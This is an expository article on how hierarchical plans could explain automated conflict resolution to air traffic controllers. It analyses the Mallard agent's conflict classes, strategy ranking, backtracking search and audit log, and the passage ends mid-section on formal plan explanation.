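# Hierarchical Plans as Explanations for Operators of Automated Traffic Control

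## What an operator needs to know about an automated decision

Air traffic controllers use radar and radio to keep aircraft a safe distance apart while moving them through shared airspace without needless delay. Researchers have tried for more than fifty years to automate controllers' decisions. Some of their systems decide in named steps. They classify the conflict (a predicted loss of the required distance between two aircraft), choose a strategy such as a change of level or a sideways offset, and break the strategy into manoeuvres, whose actions have explicit start and end conditions. The system stores the result as a hierarchical plan, in which each action belongs to a manoeuvre and each manoeuvre to a larger plan. Designers of such systems argue that an operator who sees these steps will know why the system decided as it did. Engineers have applied the same idea to keeping ships apart.

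### Two aircraft and one proposal

Suppose an aircraft with the callsign AEU666 is cruising at 33,000 feet. Another, BAW123, is at 29,000 feet and wants to climb to 35,000, on a track that crosses AEU666's at a right angle. Both have a ground speed of about 450 knots, so the distance between them shrinks by more than ten nautical miles a minute. When they are 40 miles apart, an automated system shows the controller a proposal to climb BAW123 to 32,000 feet. The two aircraft will come within five miles of each other in a little over three minutes. The radio call, the pilot's readback and the aircraft's response take up part of that time, and the controller has other traffic to watch.

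The callsigns and the solution come from Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), who use a simpler drawing of the pair in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* to illustrate what trainee controllers learn. They work in Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS (the company that controls en-route traffic over the UK), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The project develops and tests automated agents in a digital twin of the airspace over England, a simulation it built from operational data.

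A controller is responsible for a sector, one of the adjoining blocks into which airspace is divided. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the London Area Control Centre has 32 basic sectors. Staff merge these into larger groups to balance the workload, and between five and fifteen groups are usually active. One tactical controller normally runs each group, often with a planning controller alongside. The tactical controller directs traffic by issuing clearances, which are instructions to a single aircraft. The paper lists eleven common kinds, including flying a heading, going direct to a waypoint, climbing or descending to a level, changing speed and calling the next sector's frequency.

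NATS teaches its trainees to keep en-route aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Either distance is enough, so two aircraft may pass directly over one another if they are 1,000 feet apart, or fly at the same level if they stay 5 nautical miles apart.

Trainees learn not only to meet the minimum at every moment but also to give clearances that stay safe without further instruction. Suppose the controller clears BAW123 straight to 35,000 feet when the aircraft are 4,000 feet and 40 miles apart. They may stay safely separated, since a fast climb could take BAW123 through 33,000 feet well before the tracks cross, and the controller can stop a slow climb. But this clearance keeps them separated only if the climb goes as predicted or somebody steps in, and a blocked frequency or a moment's distraction could prevent the controller from doing so in time.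 Clearing BAW123 to 32,000 feet instead ensures separation, because with no further instruction it levels off 1,000 feet below AEU666 and passes underneath. Carvell and colleagues call this way of working fail-safe and describe it as the basis of all the technique taught on the course.

Under the proposed clearance, BAW123 must stop its climb and burn more fuel at a level its crew did not want, until the controller clears it higher. The controller could instead turn AEU666 behind BAW123, which would let BAW123 climb without a break but give AEU666 a longer route. There are many other options. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath et al., 2026) counts about 70 headings and 20 levels open to a single aircraft in upper airspace. Several of the possible clearances will usually be safe. If the system gives only its proposal, the controller has to work out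 why it was chosen over the others, which takes much of the effort the system was supposed to save.

### What a rationale may answer

A rationale is the set of reasons for a decision. A rationale for the proposal to BAW123 could answer any of three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

An operator needs to know what kind of situation the system thinks it is dealing with. In this case, the tracks cross, one aircraft is level, and the other needs to climb through the first one's level. A controller can check this description against the radar almost at once, and an error in it affects all the reasoning that follows. For example, if the system has an outdated record of AEU666's clearance and treats that aircraft as descending, the rest of its reasoning is not worth reading.

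An explanation of why the system chose an approach has to compare it with the alternatives. The system may have chosen a change of level because a turn would take AEU666 off its route or into airspace occupied by a third aircraft. A controller may accept the description of the conflict and still reject the approach, for instance because the neighbouring sector has agreed to receive BAW123 at 35,000 feet and there is little room left to get it there.

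An operator needs to know why the actions have these exact numbers and timing, for example why 32,000 feet and not 31,000, and why now and not in a minute. In this case, 32,000 feet is the highest level that leaves the required 1,000 feet of separation. The operator also needs to know when the manoeuvre ends. BAW123 can resume its climb once the aircraft have passed and are at least five miles apart and diverging, and a controller who knows this can judge how long the arrangement will need attention.

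None of this shows that the clearance is safe. A system can display the predicted minimum distance between the two aircraft without giving any reasons for the clearance. It can also give excellent reasons for a clearance that turns out to be unsafe because the wind forecast was wrong. Controllers need both the prediction and the reasons, and it is easy to credit one with the effects of the other.

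Automated systems differ in whether they store answers to the three questions. Agent Mallard, the prototype that Kent and colleagues describe, stores a conflict class, a strategy from a ranked list and a trigger for each action, so its memory has an entry for each question. At the other extreme, an agent trained by reinforcement learning may output only a heading. In this method, developers reward a program for good outcomes over many simulated runs until it has a policy for turning traffic situations into instructions. The numbers inside the agent's network determine the turn, but they need not correspond to anything a controller would call a crossing conflict. Developers can add software that composes a reason afterwards, but that reason may not match what produced the turn.

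Falcon, an agent from Project Bluebird, falls between these cases. It represents each aircraft's path as a string of waypoints and levels, and an evolutionary search adjusts the string until the path is safe and reasonably efficient. The display shows the planned paths and marks where Falcon plans to issue clearances. A controller can learn far more about what will happen next from this display than from a heading, but cannot see why the search settled on that path.

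Kent and colleagues conclude that operators of Mallard can understand why it chose a given approach. As it stands, this is a claim about the system's design. An entry in the system's memory helps a controller only if the display shows it in words the controller uses, while there is still time to decide.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Researchers disagree on what terms such as transparency and explainability mean. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful attempt to distinguish them for air traffic control officers (ATCOs), or controllers. It defines transparency as revealing a system's internal processes, including its algorithm and parameters, to show what the system is doing and how it works. Explainability is defined as making the system's processes and outputs understandable, to show why it did what it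 did and not something else.

They give the example of a conflict detector that exposes a neural network too complex for any controller to follow, which makes it transparent but not explainable. They consider a detector explainable but not transparent if it reports "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes" but its workings are secret for commercial reasons. This second example is hard to reconcile with their own summary, which treats transparency as the foundation of explainability. The report is also a thin explanation, because it tells the controller what kind of situation this is but not why any particular response would be right.

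Other researchers draw the line between transparency and explanation elsewhere or not at all. Fennedy and colleagues report that TAPAS, a European project on explainable automation for air traffic management, saw little reason to distinguish the two when it set the requirements for its prototype. Another European project, MAHALO, varied what it called transparency, and its fullest condition included a table showing what the automation was doing, when, how and why. By the definitions above, the "why" is explanation. A third project, ARTIMATION, compared displays it described as differing in explanation. Fennedy and colleagues suspect that the displays really differed in transparency, since each revealed more information without any guarantee that controllers understood more. A reader who compares these experiments by their labels alone will therefore match the wrong conditions.

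In much of the literature on operator displays, transparency means how much of a system's inputs, reasoning and intentions the display shows. This is broader than access to the algorithm, so Falcon's drawn paths count as transparency even though they don't show the search that produced them.

Interpretability is the loosest of the three. In machine-learning research, it commonly means that a person can follow a model directly, without a second program to explain it. A short decision tree is the standard example. Kent and colleagues call Mallard's plans "interpretable" because the plans consist of standard strategies controllers already know. They also use "transparent" for much the same quality, and define neither word. Their usage combines the claim that a person could trace the logic, given time and the documentation, with the separate claim that a controller with a conflict three minutes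 away will understand it.

### The European regulator's distinction

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, builds that difference into its guidance. Its concept paper on machine learning applications (Issue 02, March 2024) defines explainability as a capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, at the right time and in detail that suits the person receiving it. EASA calls one piece of such information an explanation.

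EASA then splits explainability by audience. Operational explainability is meant to help people who work with the system, such as pilots and controllers, understand its decisions, anticipate its behaviour and trust it to a suitable degree. Development explainability serves engineers, certification authorities and people who examine past events, such as accident investigators. They want to establish how inputs cause outputs, find the model's limits and detect bias, and EASA expects them to need far more detail.

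For BAW123, the controller might need one line, such as "Crossing traffic, stop 1,000 feet below, resume the climb when clear." An investigator would want the surveillance data the system received, its outputs and their order, and the controller's response. EASA asks developers to provide a way to record the data needed to reconstruct events like this. A hierarchical plan could supply much of what the investigator needs but could still be useless to the controller if the screen shows all of it.

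EASA proposes five attributes of operational explanations that an assessor could examine: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It also ties the need for explanation to how authority is divided between the user and the system. A system that only improves what the user perceives needs no explanations beyond what existing interface rules require. Once a system helps to choose an action, as in the scene above, the user needs explanations in order to decide. EASA lists conflict detection and resolution at the level where a system can select and carry out actions itself under human oversight. At that level, designers must weigh the operational need for an explanation against the mental effort of absorbing it.

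Issue 02 covers only machine learning, which matters for hierarchical plans because an agent built from expert-written rules falls outside it. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released in June 2026 for comment by 12 August, extends the scope to symbolic AI, meaning systems that reason over explicitly stated knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an independent essay on the draft, reports that the draft keeps the split between operational and development explainability, and that EASA does not count a conventional program, in which engineers write every rule by hand, as symbolic AI. It is not obvious whether an agent like Mallard counts as symbolic AI, since its strategies are hand-written but a search combines them.

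Even EASA sometimes treats "transparency and explainability" as a single theme. In its paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the theme covers what users, organisations and authorities need to know about a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs (EASA, 2026).

### What working control rooms use

In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues wrote that no operational system automated the controller's decisions. Existing tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, and the controller decides how to respond. They judged that ARGOS came closest to automating these decisions. ARGOS was a prototype from Eurocontrol, the European organisation that runs the upper-airspace control centre at Maastricht. It was not yet in operation, and it relied on heuristics, or practical rules, whereas much recent research uses machine learning.

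EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a system that would show the controller the set of conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them, and carry out solutions by itself under certain conditions, such as light traffic at night. A controller choosing among proposals needs an explanation that gives reasons before acting, while one supervising automatic execution mostly needs an explanation that helps them notice when the system is about to do something odd.

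One tool already in service may qualify the January 2026 statement. The trade newsletter Momberger Airport Information reported that Maastricht launched LORD, a decision-support tool built partly on research at the Delft University of Technology, in March 2024. "Decision support" can mean anything from showing the available headings to producing a finished clearance, and only a tool that produces finished clearances would contradict Carvell and colleagues.

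EASA still listed controller assistance among the applications the industry was exploring in its September 2026 paper, and it expected near-term uses of AI in aviation to be incremental. Research on how controllers use a stored rationale has therefore had to rely on prototypes, simulators and interviews, and the participants have not spent years working with a system that proposes clearances.

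## How one agent builds a plan from conflict class, strategy and manoeuvre

Agent Mallard is the clearest published example of a system that stores its decisions as a hierarchical plan. Kent and colleagues described the design in January 2026, when they had built only part of it. They wanted to fix a weakness in earlier rule-based agents, which apply a standard manoeuvre to a familiar arrangement of aircraft and assume the outcome will be safe. But a turn that separates two aircraft may put one of them in the way of a third.

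NASA's CATS-based agent, from 2002, already arranged a controller's work as a hierarchy of tasks such as monitoring traffic, detecting conflicts and carrying out manoeuvres. NASA later ran agents of this kind through large numbers of simulated scenarios to see how well procedures held up in varied traffic and weather. Those simulations were a tool for analysts, and the agents did not use them to choose between manoeuvres. Mallard, by contrast, is designed to choose by testing each candidate manoeuvre in BluebirdDT, Project Bluebird's digital twin, before it issues a clearance.

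Every few seconds, Mallard reads the position, speed and flight plan of each aircraft, simulates up to an hour of traffic, repairs the plan if the simulation contains a conflict, and issues any clearance that is due. Its plan for each aircraft extends to the edge of the sector. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) points out that Hawk, a simpler rule-based agent from the same project, does not plan beyond its next clearance.

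### Fixed routes with a lane on each side

The design depends on what NATS calls systemised airspace, where aircraft follow published routes by satellite guidance from entry to exit and controllers seldom need to turn them by hand. Each route is a series of straight legs between defined points called fixes. BluebirdDT adds a lane on either side of the route, 3.5 nautical miles from the centreline, so the left and right lanes are 7 nautical miles apart. Where the route bends, the offset lines of the two legs meet at a new turning point, so the lanes stay 7 nautical miles apart on the map for their whole length.

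With these lanes, Mallard chooses between the centreline, the left lane and the right lane instead of among some 70 headings. A lane also has an end, so if the radio fails, an aircraft in one carries on to the next fix, still inside controlled airspace. An aircraft on a heading has no set endpoint and may continue out of the sector or into other traffic.

The two lanes are far enough apart for aircraft at the same level, but each is only 3.5 miles from the centreline, less than the required 5. Moving one aircraft into a lane while the other stays on the centreline therefore does not separate them enough, so Mallard has to give instructions to both.

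Controllers in London do not routinely instruct aircraft to fly a parallel lane today, and the eleven common kinds of clearance that Pepper and colleagues list do not include one for it. The idea is plausible, though. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Performance-based Navigation (PBN)* (2022), guidance on how close together routes may run, records that NATS studied "tactical parallel offset" in flight simulators, in a programme with twelve airlines and eleven aircraft types.

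### From a single condition to a plan for the sector

The smallest parts of Mallard's plan are conditions and actions. A condition is a statement about the airspace that is either true or false at a given moment, such as "these two aircraft have passed each other". An action is an instruction in standard phraseology, such as a climb to 33,000 feet. Mallard joins them into a planned action, which Kent and colleagues define as a triple:

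*P* = ⟨trigger condition, action, completion condition⟩

Mallard issues the action only when the trigger condition is true. It then monitors the completion condition to check that the aircraft has done what the clearance required. If the pilot responds late or the aircraft climbs more slowly than expected, the completion condition stays false for too long, and Mallard can detect the deviation. The completion of one planned action is often the trigger for the next.

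| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A true-or-false statement about the airspace | The two aircraft have passed each other |
| Action | One instruction to one aircraft | Rejoin the route |
| Planned action | A trigger condition, an action and a completion condition | Once the aircraft have passed, rejoin the route; complete when back on the centreline |
| Manoeuvre | The planned actions that carry out one strategy | Move to the left lane, hold it, rejoin the route |
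| Flight plan | One aircraft's manoeuvres from entry to exit | Follow the route, avoid the oncoming aircraft, descend to the exit level |
| Airspace plan | The flight plans of all aircraft in the sector or due within 15 minutes | A set of flight plans with no conflicts between them |

The levels let Mallard replace a manoeuvre without rebuilding the whole flight plan, or adjust a planned action without changing the manoeuvres on either side. Mallard also keeps lateral and vertical instructions separate, so it can move an aircraft sideways without changing its instructions for climbing and descending.

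Mallard first gives each aircraft a nominal plan, which it would follow if there were no other traffic. The aircraft joins its route, climbs to its preferred level, and begins its descent as late as it can while still reaching the level agreed with the next sector, because flying high for longer saves fuel. Every later change departs from this plan, so the plan also serves as a baseline for judging how much worse off a conflict leaves an aircraft.

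Most triggers refer to geometry. Suppose one aircraft is flying east and another west along the same route, both at 33,000 feet with a ground speed of 450 knots, so they approach each other at 15 nautical miles a minute. Mallard has moved them into separate lanes and must decide when they can return to the centreline. A plan written in clock times might bring them back at 14:23, when the simulation predicts they will pass. If the eastbound aircraft is running a minute late, the pair are still 7.5 nautical miles apart at 14:23, and the instruction would turn them towards each other thirty seconds before they pass. If the trigger is that the aircraft have passed, the instruction comes thirty seconds later. Kent and colleagues argue that such a plan stays logically correct when wind or a slow pilot changes the timing, so Mallard can check the same plan again instead of building a new one.

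The condition still has to be the right one. In their table of plan levels, Kent and colleagues give "lateral separation greater than 5 nautical miles" as an example of a condition and rejoining the route as an example of an action. For the head-on pair, that condition would be useless as a trigger for rejoining, because it is true while the aircraft are still 100 miles apart and remains true once they are in their lanes. Only a condition that refers to passing distinguishes before the encounter from after it. A badly chosen trigger may also never become true. The aircraft would then miss its agreed exit, which Mallard treats as unsafe, and planning would start again.

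### Thirty-six conflict classes and five named strategies

When the simulation contains a conflict, Mallard classifies it by the state of the two aircraft at their predicted closest point. There are four possible vertical states: both aircraft level, one level and the other climbing, one level and the other descending, or one climbing and the other descending. The aircraft may be head-on, crossing or parallel, and their speeds may be similar or either one may be faster. These can occur in any combination, giving 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 classes. An overtake, for instance, is parallel and level, with one aircraft faster. The conflict between BAW123 and AEU666 is crossing, with one aircraft level, one climbing and similar speeds.

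It is not clear which conflict class covers two aircraft that are both climbing or both descending. Two departures on the same route could easily form such a pair, as could two arrivals. Mallard may treat them as level relative to one another, but Kent and colleagues do not say so.

The class determines which strategies Mallard considers, and in what order. Kent and colleagues publish this ranked list:

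| Priority | Strategy | What the aircraft do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lateral separation, same side | In a head-on conflict at the same level, both move to a lane on the same side |
| 2 | Level change, descent | One aircraft descends below the level of the conflict |
| 3 | Level change, climb | One aircraft climbs above the level of the conflict, if the lower level is not available |
| 4 | Exchange levels | The aircraft move apart sideways, pass through each other's levels, then rejoin their route |
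| 5 | Match speed and trail | Both fly at controlled speeds, one behind the other on the same track |
| 6 | Additional strategies | Further strategies, or variants of those above |

Only five of the six rows name a strategy. Mallard also cannot use this list for all 36 classes, because each class has its own ranking, according to the paper. For an overtake, the first choices are speed control or a temporary lane change, but the published list puts speed control fifth, and the lane change at the top is meant for head-on conflicts. Even for head-on conflicts, the list does not quite match the paper's text, where vertical separation is named before the lane change. The list shows what kind of knowledge the library holds, but not which strategy Mallard would try first in most classes.

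A strategy becomes a manoeuvre once Mallard has filled in its parameters. For the lane change, these are each aircraft's lane and the separation required before the aircraft return to the centreline. Mallard can only use strategies from its library. Kent and colleagues accept this limit because they want every plan to consist of moves that controllers already recognise.

### A head-on conflict from detection to clearances

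In this example, the eastbound and westbound aircraft from earlier are 150 nautical miles apart. Their nominal plans keep both on the centreline at 33,000 feet. In the simulation they meet in ten minutes, and they come within 5 miles of each other about twenty seconds before that.

Mallard simulates futures with different winds and slower pilots as well as the forecast one. Agents in BluebirdDT can read the forecast wind but not the wind that actually moves the aircraft, so a plan that works only in the forecast wind may fail. Mallard also simulates futures in which it loses radio contact with all the aircraft and each one continues on its last clearance for 15 minutes. It counts a loss of separation in any of these futures as a conflict. This check closely resembles the fail-safe rule that trainee controllers learn.

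The head-on pair falls into the class "head-on, level, similar speed". Mallard then traces each aircraft's path back from the unsafe moment to the planned actions in force at that point, a step Kent and colleagues call causal attribution. For both aircraft, these actions are following the centreline and holding 33,000 feet. The descents come later and play no part in the conflict, so Mallard leaves them unchanged.

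The first strategy on the list sends both aircraft to lanes on the "same side". This must mean the same side from each pilot's point of view, because the aircraft would still be head-on if both went north. The eastbound aircraft moves to its left, which is north, and the westbound aircraft moves to its left, which is south.

Mallard now edits the two flight plans, a step that Kent and colleagues call plan splicing. In each plan, it replaces the instruction to follow the centreline with the manoeuvre, in which the aircraft moves to the left lane, holds it until the other aircraft has passed, and then rejoins the route. It does not change the instructions to hold 33,000 feet and to descend later. Mallard then simulates the whole sector again and accepts the plan if it finds no conflict in any of the futures.

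Each aircraft receives a clearance into its left lane immediately, because the trigger for that action is already true. It receives a clearance to rejoin its route only after the two aircraft have passed each other. The manoeuvre therefore takes up to four radio calls, while sending one aircraft down 1,000 feet and back up would take two, but it keeps both aircraft at their preferred level. After the first crew has turned and before the second has, the two tracks are only 3.5 miles apart, so for a short time the aircraft are not yet safe from a radio failure. This matters little with ten minutes to spare, but it would matter if the conflict were detected late.

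Kent and colleagues justify the lane spacing with a short calculation. The aircraft must meet a navigation standard called RNAV 1, which they take to mean that an aircraft stays within 1 nautical mile of its lane. The lanes are 7 miles apart, so if two aircraft in neighbouring lanes each stray 1 mile towards the other, 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 miles remain, which is the required minimum.

Under RNAV 1, aircraft should stay within 1 mile of their lane for at least 95% of their flight time, according to *ENR 1.16 Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. An aircraft could therefore meet the standard and still be more than a mile off its lane for a small part of the flight. Because the calculation treats 1 mile as a hard limit, the paper's statement that RNAV 1 "guarantees" 5 miles of separation is too strong.

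The conclusion still holds on straight legs. NATS measured how far aircraft stray from their routes, using more than 35,000 flights from Heathrow and Gatwick and another 5,903 at higher levels and speeds. The aircraft kept to their routes much more closely than the standard requires. From these measurements, the CAA derived the spacing at which ordinary navigation error should cause no more than one loss of separation in 100,000 hours of a sector's operation. For straight routes in opposite directions, this spacing is the radar minimum plus 1.2 miles, or 6.2 miles in en-route airspace. Mallard's lanes are 0.8 miles further apart than that. The figure does not cover a crew that flies the wrong route or turns to avoid a storm, and the CAA expects separate safety arguments for such cases.

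Aircraft are harder to keep apart on bends because they start turning before they reach the fix, and how far they cut the corner depends on their speed and bank angle. An aircraft in the outer lane can therefore drift towards the inner one, even though the lanes are drawn 7 miles apart. For opposite-direction routes that bend together, the CAA asks for 6.6 miles if the turn is less than 25 degrees and 9.0 miles if it is between 25 and 35 degrees. Mallard's 7-mile spacing meets the first figure but is 2 miles short of the second.

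Aircraft equipped to fly a curve of fixed radius can hold the same spacing through a turn, but the CAA's *Technical specifications and applications for performance based navigation* associates that ability only with the stricter RNP family of standards. Kent and colleagues instead assume RNAV 1. If BluebirdDT reproduces the way aircraft cut corners, Mallard's own simulation should show the loss of separation at a sharp bend, and Mallard should reject the lane change there. The agent would then be safe, but it would lose its first-choice strategy on part of the route.

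### When one repair causes another conflict

A solution for two aircraft may create a problem for a third. Suppose a neighbouring route runs parallel to the first, 8 nautical miles to the north, and an aircraft on it is flying abreast of the eastbound aircraft at the same height and speed. The two are safely apart in the nominal plan, but once the eastbound aircraft moves 3.5 miles north into its left lane, only 4.5 miles remain between them.

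Mallard finds this new conflict when it simulates the sector again after the lane change. It keeps the lane change for the moment and tries to solve the second conflict in the same way as the first. It classifies the conflict, takes the highest-ranked strategy for its class, splices in the manoeuvre and simulates again. If several conflicts remain, Mallard takes the earliest first, since solving it may remove or alter later ones.

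Mallard cannot solve the second conflict by sending the eastbound aircraft back to the south. Once it has moved an aircraft in one direction, later manoeuvres may move the aircraft further that way but not back until the original danger has passed. Kent and colleagues call this rule a monotonic axis constraint. Without it, the search could alternate endlessly between sending the aircraft north to avoid one conflict and south to avoid the next. The rule applies separately to lateral and vertical movement, so Mallard can still change the aircraft's level.

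Suppose Mallard sends the eastbound aircraft down to 32,000 feet, and the next simulation is free of conflicts. Mallard accepts this plan and stops searching. The descent alone would have solved the original problem. The eastbound aircraft could have stayed on the centreline, passed 1,000 feet below the westbound one, and kept its 8 miles from the neighbour. Mallard never tried that plan because it follows the first-ranked strategy as far as it can before going back to try the second.

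Kent and colleagues acknowledge that they accept the first safe plan instead of the best one, which saves much computation. They expect the ranking to favour simple plans and say that the first safe plan will typically be among those with the fewest manoeuvres. The search order supports this only weakly, because a safe plan with three manoeuvres from the first strategy will always be chosen over a plan with one manoeuvre from the second.

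The search may add at most three manoeuvres to the plan it started with. If conflicts remain after the third, Mallard undoes the last manoeuvre and tries the next strategy in its place. If no strategies are left for that conflict, it goes back one step further and changes the previous manoeuvre. This method, called backtracking, always ends because the number of manoeuvres and the list of strategies are both finite.

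The limit of three applies to the sector, not to each conflict, so Mallard can fail even when every conflict is easy to solve. Suppose the simulated hour contains four unrelated conflicts. Mallard solves three, reaches the limit and reports failure, unless one of its manoeuvres happens to solve two conflicts at once. Such failures may be rarer in practice than this example suggests, since Mallard checks the sector every few seconds and can deal with conflicts as new aircraft appear. Kent and colleagues say they chose the limit during testing and that it could be higher.

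Raising it is expensive. Assume that each conflict has six possible strategies, counting the last row of the published list as one. Mallard evaluates the starting plan once, then up to 6 plans with one manoeuvre, 36 with two and 216 with three:

1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259

A fourth manoeuvre would add 1,296 evaluations. The constraints on reversing a choice remove some of these plans, and most searches should end early. The head-on pair alone needs only two evaluations, one to find the conflict and one to confirm that the lane change works.

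Kent and colleagues do not report how long an evaluation takes. BluebirdDT can run at up to 200 times real time, according to Pepper and colleagues, so simulating an hour of traffic takes at least 18 seconds. At that speed, running all 259 evaluations one after another would take about 78 minutes if each covered a single future, but each covers several. Mallard would need a faster version of the simulation for its own planning, and may well use one, because even one 18-second evaluation doesn't fit into a cycle that repeats every few seconds. Kent and colleagues propose testing several strategies at once on separate processor cores, which would shorten the search but not the individual simulations.

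If the search fails, Mallard falls back on a simple vertical manoeuvre. It finds unoccupied levels for both aircraft, sends them there immediately, and alerts the controller that human attention is needed. The fallback ignores fuel economy and the levels agreed with the next sector. In the published algorithm, it is also the only solution Mallard returns without checking it by simulation, a check the rest of the design relies on. Kent and colleagues count each use of the fallback as a failure in their tests.

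### What the design assumes and how much of it exists

Mallard depends on pilots complying with their clearances, aircraft navigating to the required standard, and lanes remaining usable. A line of thunderstorms would make lanes unusable, because aircraft would leave their routes to avoid it. Kent and colleagues propose that control then return to human controllers or pass to a different tool.

The agent also solves conflicts two aircraft at a time. It can work through a chain of conflicts, as the example with the neighbouring aircraft shows, but it may not be able to resolve a dense cluster in which many aircraft constrain one another. Mallard may also classify an unsafe plan as safe if the digital twin it uses for simulation has the wrong position for an aircraft or models its climb rate poorly.

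By January 2026, Kent and colleagues had implemented the plan levels, the link to the digital twin, conflict detection and classification, and the core strategies for common classes. They do not list the backtracking search among the finished components. Some version of it must have been running, since they describe choosing the depth limit during testing, but they do not say how complete it was. They had also built prototype displays and taken UK controllers through the logic in structured walkthroughs.

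The first tests used a few of the exercises that NATS sets its trainees, with isolated conflicts. Kent and colleagues report that Mallard resolved the conflicts in these simplified scenarios without causing new ones in the digital twin. They do not give the number of scenarios, the success rate, or how often the search had to backtrack or fell back on the emergency manoeuvre. The tests are evidence that the parts work together, but they provide little evidence about busy traffic, where the depth limit and the computation needed for simulation would matter most.

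Carvell and colleagues had yet to assess the agent fully on the trainee exercises and planned to do so once it was mature. Project Bluebird has since published more work on its agents, but the November 2026 study by Procter and colleagues covers only Hawk and Falcon. The January paper therefore remains the main public evidence of what Mallard can do.

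## What the plan's record can and cannot explain

Kent and colleagues argue that Mallard's plans leave an audit trail that lets an operator trace what the agent instructed, why, and when it determined that the instruction was necessary. Anyone can check part of this claim without an experiment by taking the log of a single decision and seeing which of a controller's questions can be answered from the log.

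Kent and colleagues do not print a log, but they describe a history that links each conflict to its class, the chosen strategy and the resulting changes to the flight plans. For the eastbound and westbound aircraft that meet head-on at 33,000 feet, it might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Eastbound and westbound aircraft, both at 33,000 feet, in ten minutes |
| Class | Head-on, level, similar speed |
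| Planned actions responsible | Both aircraft follow the centreline |
| Strategy | Lateral separation, same side |
| Change to each plan | Move to the left lane now, hold it until the aircraft have passed, rejoin the route |
| Simulation of the new plan | No conflict in any simulated future |

An explanation is faithful if it reports the steps that produced the decision. This log is almost guaranteed to be faithful because it consists of the search's own records, not reasons that other software composed afterwards. However, it can still leave a controller's question unanswered.

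### What will happen, when, and what if the wind changes

The controller can read the whole course of the manoeuvre from the log. The log also shows when each clearance is due, as long as the display separates the condition for giving the clearance from the prediction of when that condition will be met. For example, the clearance to rejoin the route is due once the aircraft have passed each other, which is predicted to happen in ten minutes.

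Suppose the forecast missed a 30-knot wind from the west. The eastbound aircraft's ground speed rises from 450 to 480 knots and the westbound aircraft's falls to 420. They still close at 900 knots and meet after ten minutes, but 5 miles further east than planned. The trigger still works because it depends on the aircraft passing each other, not on where they pass. But the controller may be asking because the route bends near the new meeting point, where the lanes separate aircraft less reliably.

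The log shows that the plan was safe in the winds Mallard simulated, but the controller would need to know which winds those were to judge whether they include today's. Kent and colleagues say that Mallard samples variations in the conditions, but not how many it tries or how large they are.

Mallard may also replace the plan when the wind changes. The old log then explains a plan that is no longer in force, but the controller wants to know why the plan changed. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), Baier, Keane and colleagues list how to explain changes an agent makes to its plan between deciding and acting as an open problem in their field.

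### Why this strategy and not another

According to earlier research summarised in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), people who know a domain well mostly ask about single decisions and why the system did one thing rather than another. A controller might well ask why Mallard is using lanes when it could instead send one aircraft down 1,000 feet with fewer radio calls.

The log explains why Mallard chose the lane change, but not why it didn't choose the descent. Mallard tried the lane change because it ranks first for the conflict class, and accepted it because the simulation showed no conflict. The log contains nothing about a descent because Mallard stopped at the first safe plan and never simulated one. The sooner Mallard finds a safe plan, the less evidence the log contains about alternatives. The log also cannot show whether a better plan existed, since Mallard didn't search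 any further.

The log also omits the experts' reasons for their ranking. They presumably preferred lanes for reasons such as keeping both aircraft at an efficient level, but the log stores only the order. A controller can learn which rule Mallard followed but not whether the rule suits the traffic on the screen. Kent and colleagues report that the ranking has already been refined in response to controllers' comments, and they propose to document where controllers would choose differently and why. If they attached those reasons to the list, the log could include them.

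A harder search leaves more evidence. If Mallard had tried the descent and found a third aircraft at 32,000 feet, the log could include the predicted loss of separation, and the controller could check it against the radar. This is the best answer to "why not another?" that the record can contain, provided the log keeps failed attempts. Kent and colleagues describe a history that includes the selected strategy, but they do not mention the rejected ones.

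Even then, "rejected" would mean that the strategy caused new conflicts and that Mallard failed to repair them within its limit of three manoeuvres. With six strategies per conflict, Mallard may simulate up to 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 plans before it rejects a first manoeuvre. The entry for the descent would mean that Mallard found no safe plan that began with a descent and added at most two more manoeuvres, although a fourth manoeuvre might have worked. The published algorithm returns the same empty result whether it runs out of strategies or reaches the limit, so the developers would have to record which of these happened.

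Mallard rules out some options before simulating them. In the example with the neighbouring route, the rule against reversing a manoeuvre bars Mallard from sending the eastbound aircraft back south after the lane change. A controller who took over the sector at that point might ask why Mallard plans a descent when a small move south would do, because they did not see the earlier decision that ruled out the move. A log of simulated plans would omit the southward option unless the developers also recorded each barred strategy and the earlier choice that barred it.

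The log also cannot show that the class was right. It records that Mallard treated the two speeds as similar, but Kent and colleagues do not publish the difference at which "similar" becomes "faster", or the angle at which a crossing conflict becomes a parallel one. Controllers who watched Hawk for Procter and colleagues dismissed the problem it identified with one aircraft catching another at 12 knots, or one mile every five minutes. A perfectly faithful log would have reproduced Hawk's output, and they would still have disagreed with it. They could disagree only because the display showed them which aircraft Hawk treated as relevant, which is a good argument for showing the class.

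### Explaining a step by its place in the plan

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, gave a formal account of how a hierarchical plan can explain its own steps. Their plans store two kinds of link. A decomposition link records that a step came from breaking down a larger task, and a causal link records that a step brings about a condition another step needs. Two of their rules are:

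CR(*s*, *p*, *s′*) ∧ Nec(*s′*) ⇒ Nec(*s*)

DR(*s*, *m*, *s′*) ∧ Nec(*s′*) ⇒ Nec(*s*)

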